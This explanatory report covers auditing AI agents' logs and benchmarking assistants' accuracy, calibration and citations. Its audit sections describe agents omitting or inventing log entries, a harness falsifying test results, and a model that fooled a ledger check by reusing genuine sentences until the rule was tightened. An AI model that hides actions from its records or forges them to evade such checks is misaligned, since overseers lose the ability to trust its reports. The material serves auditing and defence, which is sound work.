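An auditor can reach three verdicts on the claim that every action met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. If the breach is an omission, such as a missing approval, the log that should contain the approval must be complete for that period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and all of those actions conformed. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it. Without this third verdict, an auditor who found a gap in the records would have to clear or accuse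 the operator without grounds.

In Zhao's worked case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. This is too vague to audit because it specifies no policy version, period, record or writer. The firm could instead make the auditable claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. That policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant listing the recipient and the attachment's hash before the email goes out. The new claim is narrower, since it leaves out emails without attachments and a person can approve a batch of documents for one recipient at once.

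The agent keeps its own log, an authorization server records the permissions it grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries and hashes each attachment. The agent's configuration shows that it could email any domain, even though its task involved only one outside lawyer, but the configuration cannot show what the agent sent in March.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Finding |
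|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Names grant g-5531 | Alvarez approved that grant three seconds before sending | Meets the policy |
| tx-23 | A confirmation in the chat window, no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Violates the policy |
| tx-31 | No grant and no shared identifier | Missing for that hour | Undecidable |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the gateway recorded delivery one second after the agent's entry, to the same recipient and with the same attachment hash. Three separately written records agree. To support the claim about March, the auditor would need the same result for every email in the gateway's log, not just this one.

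Email tx-23 went to a press address on 6 March. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation under Alvarez's name, but P-7 requires a grant from the server, and the server has none. This one email contradicts the claim about the whole month. The records can't show whether Alvarez wanted to send it, because Alvarez may have clicked "yes" knowing what would happen, or somebody else may have been at the keyboard.

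In the case of tx-31, the firm lost an hour of the server's log when it moved its storage. The missing grant might never have existed, or its record might have been lost with that hour of the log, so it would be a mistake to report a violation. The auditor can still report the loss as a record-keeping failure.

The email gateway recorded four deliveries from the agent's account, but the agent's log had only three entries. The log was signed and chained, and it passed its checks. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway recorded which program sent each message, the auditor could tell whether the agent sent it.

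### What agents add to ordinary audit practice

Zhao derives three conditions from this case, each of which an auditor needs before finding a claim supported.

The first is coverage, which requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as the log of a gateway that every email has to pass through. A company's accounts can usually be checked against its bank's statements and its customers' files, but an agent's log has no matching outside record unless somebody arranges for one.

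The second condition is that an independent record shows a person approved the specific arguments of the action, such as a message's recipient and attachment. A record of approvals written by the agent itself is not independent evidence. The third is that auditors test completeness separately from integrity, since a log can pass every signature check and still have entries missing.

The proof compares two cases. In the first, an agent sends emails a and b with valid grants and email c without one, and omits c from its log. In the second, it sends only a and b. The two logs are identical, so an auditor who reads nothing else must give the same verdict on both. Only "undecidable" is correct in both cases, because "supported" would be wrong in the first and "contradicted" would be wrong in the second. Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints of the agent's own entries make no difference, because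 both logs pass those checks. Alglave and Cousot's theorem about an unrecorded edit relies on the same reasoning.

Disproving the operator's claim is therefore much easier than supporting it. One authenticated email and a complete grant log are enough to contradict the claim, while supporting it requires records that would have exposed any violation. Even meeting all three conditions may not be enough, for instance if the agent can reach a mail server without going through the gateway.

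The proof assumes that the independent writers are accurate and that the agent's side may omit actions but never invents them. The second assumption is doubtful, given what Dai and colleagues made aider do. The conclusion about support still holds without it, since an agent that can also invent entries is even harder to clear. The finding on tx-23 would be weaker, because other people could use the agent's mail account and only the agent's own entry establishes that the agent sent the email.

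Zhao invented the records and ran no agent, so the case cannot show how often the method would reach a verdict on real logs. It still gives buyers a good question for a vendor that advertises tamper-proof logs: what record of the same actions exists that the agent does not write?

### What a reader can tell from one record

Most agent frameworks today probably don't keep a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent. Dai and colleagues examined the source code of sixteen frameworks and found no such record in any of them. Three kept a log to which that software could only add entries, in one case with a checksum it calculated itself, and the other thirteen kept nothing similar. An AI model made these judgements and had to quote the file and line for each. A model from another company also found that no framework met the standard, though it gave one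 partial credit. Human annotators did not check this property, so the finding rests on the two models' reading of the code.

To test whether an auditor could spot problems by carefully reading the harness's record alone, the researchers had five coding harnesses carry out fourteen tasks. Eight tasks recreated software failures from real companies, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. The researchers then made an altered copy of each of 115 records by removing an item, changing one or inventing one. They revised the copies until a strong model, shown the original and the copy side by side, could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. Three AI models and groups of three people then judged records one at a time.

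| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 44 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 29 points |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% | 27 points |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but mainly because it was quick to flag any record. Even Sonnet 5's low rate of false alarms would be a problem in practice. If one record in 100 were altered, then among 10,000 records it would flag 49 altered ones and 495 clean ones, so about ten in eleven of its warnings would be false. Clumsier tampering would be easier to spot, and newer models may do better, but no reader can detect an omission that leaves no trace in the record.

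The aider runs suggest the same. When asked directly whether a record was faithful, Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones, which is little better than guessing in a sample this small. It flagged all 14 records containing an invented sentence. But when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time. DeepSeek flagged 11 of the 14 records with an invented sentence, but also 11 of the 14 honest ones.

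Logs still helped the three models diagnose the software fault. They named it correctly in 74 to 91 percent of runs with the log, against 17 percent or less when they saw only the final code. But they overstated the independent support for their evidence. Each model had to quote the passages behind its answers and state whether anything besides the agent's own words supported each passage. The share of quotations for which the models claimed such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that had it. A manager who uses one AI model to review another's log may therefore get the right diagnosis along with a false assurance that independent evidence backs it.

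### Adding a second writer

As a remedy, Dai and colleagues tested a ledger kept outside the harness. A harness has to call the model and act on files and programs, so they recorded events at both points. One part of the ledger holds every request to the model and every reply, and another holds every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the harness's record with the ledger to find events the record omits and entries with no match in the ledger, which are inventions or rewrites.

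The fairest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, for which the researchers had fixed all the comparison rules before any records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations: 19 of 19 invented items, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarm on the 84 clean records. (It did report omissions in 15 of them, but these were the tool calls that SWE-agent really had dropped.)

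In an earlier test, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the rules for the comparison. The comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but under the rules the researchers had fixed beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records. Most of the 37 were flagged because the harness never sent a final tool output back to the model, which is harmless. After the researchers saw the records and added exceptions, only one false alarm remained. A firm that connects a new harness to such a ledger should expect to spend time adjusting the rules in a similar way.

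The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and the ledger, and asked it to add invented text that the software would not detect. It failed in all 65 attempts with newly written text. It succeeded in all 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the software checked only whether the model had ever produced that sentence. The researchers then let each genuine sentence count only once, and all 50 attempts in the next round failed. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

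A second record is useful only if whoever keeps it is independent and honest. In the GPT-5.5 runs, the harness could not write to the ledger or reach the internet except through the logging software. The operator could still have falsified the ledger, so the researchers obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls, which matched the ledger exactly. Firms whose model provider keeps no such copies would have to trust whoever runs the ledger. If the same company runs both the agent and the ledger, a match between their records shows an outsider only that two of the company's systems agree.

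A harness can also give the model false information. In 14 runs, the researchers intercepted the results of software tests and changed "failed" to "passed" before either the model or the record received them. The part of the ledger that recorded model traffic therefore contained the same false results. The other part had recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded, and this revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed. But the exit code could not show that someone had changed a figure in the output of a program that ran successfully.

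All the tasks involved code and lasted at most seven minutes, and the researchers made the alterations themselves. The detection rates are therefore little evidence of how often real records are false or how well the method would work on a week-long task. An assistant that sends mail and changes calendar entries also acts on systems that belong to other companies. A ledger of local files and processes would miss most of what matters there, so the second writer would have to be something like Zhao's mail gateway.

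### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to VDE, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, let the provider follow its performance after sale, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. Logs from systems that identify people remotely from biometric data must also include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

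Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limitations and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. As Zhao notes, a log of confirmations is evidence of neither. It can even be evidence of the opposite. If one employee approved 200 emails in ten minutes, three seconds each, nobody would believe the employee had read them. Zhao therefore prefers that people approve a defined batch of actions through the authorization server instead of clicking on each one.

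Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them when it came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, it is 2 August 2028. An assistant that summarises supply contracts may never fall into either category, because classification depends on how a system is used.

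The delay was partly due to late technical standards, according to a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). A company that follows a European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the Act once the EU has cited the standard in its Official Journal. The first standard written for the Act came out in July 2026, but CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for quality management, not logging.

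Two standards for AI logging are in development. ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, contains the general technical requirements and a model for structuring the information. The European draft, EN 18229-1, builds on it and connects it to the Act, as Smith (2026) describes in *Two standards, one architecture*. The ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft by June 2026 and was still at that stage in September. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and was "under approval" in late September. CEN lists 30 May 2027 as its publication date. Under a temporary rule in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), an AI standard that receives a positive response can skip the formal vote, with the comments left for the next edition.

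The European draft's definition of an event includes an expected change that fails to happen, so a missing approval could count as something to log. If a system could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires the operator to keep the logs until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it.

Its definition of traceability is less reassuring, because a record with a single writer could meet it. Under that definition, an authority or the provider should be able to reconstruct, from logs that the AI system generates automatically, whether the system stayed within its intended purpose and matched the version on the market. Zhao objects similarly that Article 12 itself requires recording but does not name the records or writers that would settle a particular claim. A provider could meet this logging duty and still be unable to show that a person approved every email.

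### Privacy and storage

A log detailed enough to settle disputes also records people's work in detail and is a target for thieves. Bengio and colleagues note that agent logs may contain users' inputs and sensitive tool arguments, and so need protection separate from the agent's own. The contract assistant's log could reveal the firm's prices, its negotiators' names and when each of them stopped work. A second log writer creates another copy of the data, which Zhao would limit to the fields that the decision rule needs. According to VDE's summary, the draft international standard reserves long-term storage for logs that the law requires, and allows outsiders access only if they have permission and can store and delete the data securely.

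Storing hashes instead of text reduces the exposure, and Beshane's prototype does this with users' prompts. However, hashing alone protects short or predictable content poorly. Anyone who knows that an entry is the hash of a notice period can hash "30 days", "60 days" and "90 days" and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing it prevents this, as long as the number stays secret. Storing only hashes in the chain also helps with deletion, because the firm can erase the text and the random number when a customer asks, and the chain will still pass its checks. An auditor will then know that an entry existed but not what was in it.

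The ledger's storage needs are manageable. In the Hearsay tests, it needed at least 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked. It actually used 2.78 times as much, because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version.

Beshane measured a less obvious drawback of logging, the time it takes to make sure that an entry will survive a crash. If an agent acts before its log entry reaches the disk, a power failure in between leaves an action without a record. Beshane's prototype handled about 27,000 decisions a second when it did not wait for the disk, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. Waiting reduced that to about 240 a second and raised the delay to 16 milliseconds. That could be too slow for a busy payment system, but it still allows more than 20 million decisions a day, and nobody will notice a 16-millisecond delay before an email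 goes out.

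## Benchmarks of correctness, confidence and abstention

An activity log can show that an assistant opened the termination clause, but not whether it read the clause correctly. To decide which answers to check, the manager needs to know how often the assistant is right, whether its stated confidence tracks its accuracy, and whether it declines to answer when it doesn't know. Benchmarks can measure all three, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

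### Right, wrong and declined answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures how well models recall facts. For the original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer from memory, without documents or web search, and are told to answer only if they are confident. Another model grades the answers. For a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, it marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and an admission of not knowing as not attempted.

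If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

Accuracy and net score cover all the questions. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. Those questions also include the ones it answered partially or not at all.

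Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, leads with an accuracy of 79 percent and a net score of 67. The other figures follow from these two. Out of every 100 questions:

- it gets 79 right and 12 wrong (79 − 67);
- it declines the other 9 or answers them partially;
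- its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57 percent;
- ignoring partial answers, it attempts 91 questions and gets 79 of those right, or about 87 percent.

(Because the published figures are rounded, the hallucination rate could be anywhere from 51 to 63 percent.)

A hallucination rate of 57 percent means that when the model lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one 57 percent of the time. This happens on few questions because the model usually has the right answer, but a reader could easily take the rate to mean that the model makes up more than half its answers.

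The hallucination rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a later version correctly answers five of the questions that Fable 5.2 declines, and nothing else changes. It still gives 12 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate is now 12 ÷ 16, or 75 percent. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10 percent in the company's overall index and avoiding hallucination a weight of 5 percent, so the improved version would lose about 0.4 points on the index.

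Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. It therefore gives wrong answers to at most 4 questions in 100, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2, but the rate does not show how many questions it answers. LFM3-1.7B, which has 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, is third at 8 percent. A model that small can't store many of these facts, so it presumably gets its low rate by declining most of the questions.

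Which kind of model is better depends on the stakes. A hypothetical cautious model that gets 50 questions right, gets 2 wrong and declines 48 has a hallucination rate of 4 percent and a net score of 48, well below Fable 5.2's 67. But the net score weights right and wrong answers equally. If a right answer is worth €300 and a wrong one costs €1,000, as in the manager's case, 100 unchecked questions yield €13,000 from the cautious model and €11,700 from Fable 5.2.

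If the manager can check answers, 87 percent is well below the 98.1 percent at which checking is no longer worthwhile. The manager would have to check every answer unless the model's confidence showed which ones were doubtful.

### Measuring confidence

If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that is right 70 percent of the time overall could achieve this by stating 70 percent confidence for every answer. Its stated confidence would be accurate on average but would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

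The calibration gap is the average stated confidence minus the share of answers that are right. A positive gap means overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Suppose two assistants give the same four answers about a contract but differ in their confidence:

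| Answer | Result | Confidence of A | Squared difference | Confidence of B | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | Right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Payment term | Right | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Governing law | Right | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Liability cap | Wrong | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Average | 0.75 right | 0.875 | 0.218 | 0.70 | 0.075 |

Assistant A has a calibration gap of +0.125, and B has a gap of −0.05. Most of A's Brier score comes from its one confident mistake. If the manager checked only answers with confidence below 0.5, they would find B's error but miss A's.

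The Brier score, where lower is better, rewards a model for stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is p and the model states q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The first term is zero when q equals p. The second is largest when p is one half, so even a model that states its true chance scores worse when it is unsure than when it is certain that its answer is right or certain that it is wrong.

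ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, used the score to test 15 models in July 2026. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that models could not have seen them in training. The questions cover spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that almost nobody could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered the whole set three times and gave a probability with every answer.

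| Tested | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning) | 0.117 | 76.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model but not the best calibrated. Its Brier score equaled Opus 4.6's after rounding. Before rounding, Opus's was better, but by much less than the scores varied between runs. A second measure groups answers by stated confidence and compares each group's confidence with its accuracy. The average difference was 8.6 points for Gemini, 6.9 for Opus and 5.3 for the volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question.

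Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and stating 25 percent confidence each time. The guesser has an advantage because it is always certain that it is guessing. A model that is right 60 percent of the time and states 60 percent every time scores 0.24. Compared with the score each model would have had by stating its own accuracy for every answer, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did very badly, with 0.367 instead of about 0.25. The other four came close to that score or beat it, so their confidence was of little or moderate use for picking out errors but was not wildly misleading.

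Buyers may struggle to find calibration figures for models released since the test, such as Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results, although they may have missed isolated cases. Even well-calibrated confidence figures help only if people act on them, and experiments with users are needed to test whether they do.

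### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and testing both reward guessing. They set out the argument more fully in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

Errors start in pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. The model can learn the patterns of spelling and grammar, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, because these appear so often in the text.

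Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. But most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns none. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores, so they end up favouring models that guess.

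A comparison of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, shows the effect:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −5 |

A leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

Accuracy scoring also discourages developers from adopting a simple remedy, which is to have the model answer twice and decline if the answers disagree. When Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, its net score rose from 43 to 52 but its accuracy fell from 71 to 61 percent. The results show that accuracy scoring penalises caution, but not how much of today's hallucination comes from that penalty.

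### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining earns 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above L ÷ (1 + L). This threshold is 50 percent for a penalty of 1, 75 percent for a penalty of 3 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. A user could then set the penalty to match the stakes, and the model could answer or decline accordingly.

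In tests, this has worked only partly. Kalai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 SimpleQA questions with stated scoring rules. All four models declined more often as the required confidence rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, each would still have scored higher by declining every question.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found almost no response to the stated penalty for wrong answers. They gave ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, questions ranging from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. They raised the penalty as high as 100, at which a model should answer only if it is more than 99 percent sure. The models kept answering nearly everything, even when told to use their confidence to decide whether to answer. The two studies differ in their models, questions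 and wording, and any of these might explain why one found a partial response and the other almost none.

Wang and colleagues then asked the models for a confidence figure with each answer and used a simple rule, instead of the models' own decisions, to discard answers below the required confidence level. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the results of all ten models. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But no model scored above zero, the score for declining every question, because their stated confidence was too high and the rule couldn't correct it. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89 percent and differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 points.

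The share of questions that a model declines can also be misleading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. With the required confidence set at 75 percent, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions declined from 20 to 91 percent. With that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50 to 90 percent changed the share by less than one percentage point. So the models responded to the option to abstain and hardly at all to the required confidence. Larger models may do better, but a vendor can't show that its assistant says "I don't know" at the right times just by showing that it says so often.

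### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers instead of a single one. It guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least, say, 90 percent of the time, even when the model's confidence figures are poor.

Suppose the manager has 99 old contracts whose notice periods are known, and the assistant gives a probability to each of four options: 30, 60, 90 and 180 days. The method has four steps:

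1. For each old contract, calculate a score of 1 minus the probability that the assistant gave to the right option. A high score means that the right answer surprised the assistant.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest. Say it is 0.85.
3. For a new contract, keep every option whose own score is 0.85 or less, which means every option with a probability of at least 0.15.
4. If the assistant gives 90 days a probability of 0.70, 60 days 0.20, 30 days 0.07 and 180 days 0.03, report "90 or 60 days".

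If the new contract is the same kind of case as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 lowest, in which case the set contains the right option. This guarantee doesn't require the assistant to be calibrated. Poor probabilities make the sets larger and less useful, but the sets still contain the right option 90 percent of the time.

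The manager could accept sets with one option and check the rest. But the 90 percent is an average over all contracts and may not hold for the sets the manager accepts. If 60 of 100 contracts produce a single option, all ten permitted misses could be among those 60, and only 83 percent of accepted answers would be right. The method also needs a list of possible answers, so it suits notice periods better than a free-text summary of an indemnity clause.

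The guarantee depends on future cases resembling past ones. (Strictly, the old and new cases must be exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely.) A new supplier with unusual contracts or an update to the model would break this assumption. Moon's study shows how a simpler method that relies on a similar assumption can fail. An outside cut-off of 75 percent, tuned on one set of trivia questions, was too lenient on a second set, where it did worse than declining everything. A cut-off tuned on the second set was too cautious on the first.

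### The user's own task and the next update

A high score on AA-Omniscience is weak evidence that an assistant will summarize contracts accurately. The benchmark tests what a model remembers, but an assistant summarizing a contract is given the text and can fail by skipping a page or misreading a clause. The benchmark also does not test whether a cited passage supports an answer. In its first round, models from three developers led in the six subject areas, and Jackson and colleagues advise choosing a model by its results in the relevant area.

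Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis also runs, is a closer match. It has 120 private legal tasks, and work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement. But its documents are not the manager's, and the assistant the firm bought may use different instructions and tools.

The firm may not be getting all its answers from the model named on the leaderboard. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, a safety mechanism passed flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in about 8 percent of tasks across the company's tests. The results for Fable 5.2 carry the label "Default Fallback", which suggests a similar arrangement.

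Updates can change a model's behaviour without changing its net score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the same net score as Fable 5 on the earlier version of the benchmark, although its accuracy had risen from 65.4 to 67.2 percent and its hallucination rate from 63.6 to 72.6 percent. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave nearly two more right answers and two more wrong ones, which makes it worse for anyone who loses more from an error than they gain from a right answer. The hallucination rate can also rise when the net score improves. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 gained 7 points over Opus 4.8 while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points, to 50 percent.

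Changes to a benchmark also affect its scores. New grading models slightly raised scores across the tests that Artificial Analysis (2026) updated in August. Most models score lower on AA-Omniscience v1.1 than on the first version because the easy questions were removed. Two models' scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same version of a benchmark.

To learn how reliable the assistant is on the firm's own contracts, the manager would have to test it on a random sample of them. If the assistant makes no errors on 50 contracts, its true error rate could still be nearly 6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To support a claim at the same confidence level that the assistant gets at least 98 percent of contracts right, the manager would need a sample of 149 with no errors. The manager would need to repeat the test after any update to the model.

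## Checks of answers and citations in deployed assistants

Testing the assistant on sample contracts gives the manager an average error rate, but doesn't show which sentence in a particular answer is wrong. When an assistant searches the web and links its sentences to pages, a reader can check each sentence against its page. Each link is a provenance record of the page a sentence supposedly came from, and that record can be wrong even when the link works.

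### Four tests of a citation

Suppose the manager asks whether the firm should move its suppliers to electronic invoices. The assistant answers that electronic invoicing cuts late payments by 40 percent and links to a page on a trade association's website. According to the page, late payments fell by 40 percent in a year at 12 Danish wholesalers that had switched. Several of them had also hired more accounts staff.

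| Test | What passes | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Link | The page opens | The association has deleted the page |
| Relevance | The page is about the same subject | The page is about warehouse safety |
| Support | The page contains the stated facts | The page gives a fall of 14 percent |
| Strength | The sentence goes no further than the evidence | The page covers only 12 Danish wholesalers |

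The assistant's sentence passes the first three tests and fails the fourth. This failure is easy to miss because a reader who opens the page and searches for "40 percent" will find it. Only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links at all (Reeves, 2026, *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*).

A citation can pass all four tests and still mislead if the cited page is false. In October 2026 a firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted to making up survey data. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good reported in *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (2026) that the firm's polls had appeared in chatbots' answers about 15 races in the US midterm elections. A chatbot that repeated one of those polls and linked to it correctly identified the source of a false number.

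### Working links, missing facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran the first three tests on 14 models. Each model worked as a research agent, searching the web and writing reports with links in answer to questions from a set of 130. The scoring had three steps:

1. A conventional program, with no AI model involved, split each report into sentences and matched them to links. A link at the end of a passage counted for all the unlinked sentences before it.
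2. Software tried to fetch every linked page.
3. A judge model decided whether the page was on the sentence's subject and, separately, whether it supported the sentence's facts. Facts that the page contradicted or left out counted as failures, as did doubtful cases.

| Model | Link works | Page relevant | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
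| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For each of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent of pages were relevant, but only 39 to 77 percent of facts were supported. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations. Developers have released newer models since, so the ranking is out of date.

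A working link to a relevant page is therefore weak evidence that a sentence is right. It mainly helps by making checking cheaper. In the earlier example, a €15 check is worth paying for only if accuracy is below about 98.1 percent. If a link straight to the right paragraph cuts the cost to €3, the check is worth paying for whenever accuracy is below about 99.6 percent.

Searching more did not help. Onweller and colleagues varied the number of tool calls that two models could make and measured how often the linked page supported the facts:

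| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout. Onweller and colleagues think that the models confuse facts when they have to combine too many sources. The scoring method may also explain part of the fall, because it compared a sentence with each linked page separately. A sentence that drew one fact from each of two pages could fail against both, and long searches probably produce more sentences like that. Either way, a reader who opens one link in a heavily researched report is less likely to find the facts there.

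### Where the error enters

A research agent usually consists of several components, each an AI model with its own instructions. Searchers find and summarize pages, researchers turn the results into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Any of these stages could drop the link to the source of the 40 percent figure, or the detail that the figure refers to 12 Danish wholesalers.

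Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced such errors back through three open-source systems. They started from a badly supported sentence in the final report and compared it with the material that the component writing it had received. This could reveal one of four errors:

- the material did not support the sentence, which they call a hallucination;
- the material supported it but had no citation of its own;
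- the material had a citation, which the component dropped;
- the component kept some of the citations that the sentence needed but not all.

If the component had made none of these errors, they repeated the test on the component that had supplied the material.

In Nvidia's AI-Q, 71 percent of the sampled sentences from the researcher component contained mistakes, compared with 31 percent of those from the orchestrator. Yet 85 percent of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator. One reason is that many of the researcher's sentences never reach the report. Another is that the tracing works backwards from the report and stops at the first fault, so when both components erred, it attributes the error to the orchestrator.

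Components that summarised a single page made mistakes in 1 to 15 percent of cases, compared with 62 percent for AI-Q's searcher when it summarised all the pages from a search together.

The kind of error also varied. About 70 percent of the AI-Q orchestrator's errors were faulty citations for information it really had received. In MS-Agent, some final reports cited the system's internal notes by number, which is useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, mostly hallucinated, often by attaching a precise invented statistic to a real page. (The invented cases that lawyers have cited in court filings are a better-known relative of this error.)

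Hirsch and colleagues found two simple changes to AI-Q that seemed to improve its citations. One gave the orchestrator extracts from the pages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. With each change, the share of claims with adequate citations rose from about 65 to 70 percent. The test had only 50 questions and the standard errors were three to four points, so some of that gain may be luck.

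### Claims that go further than their sources

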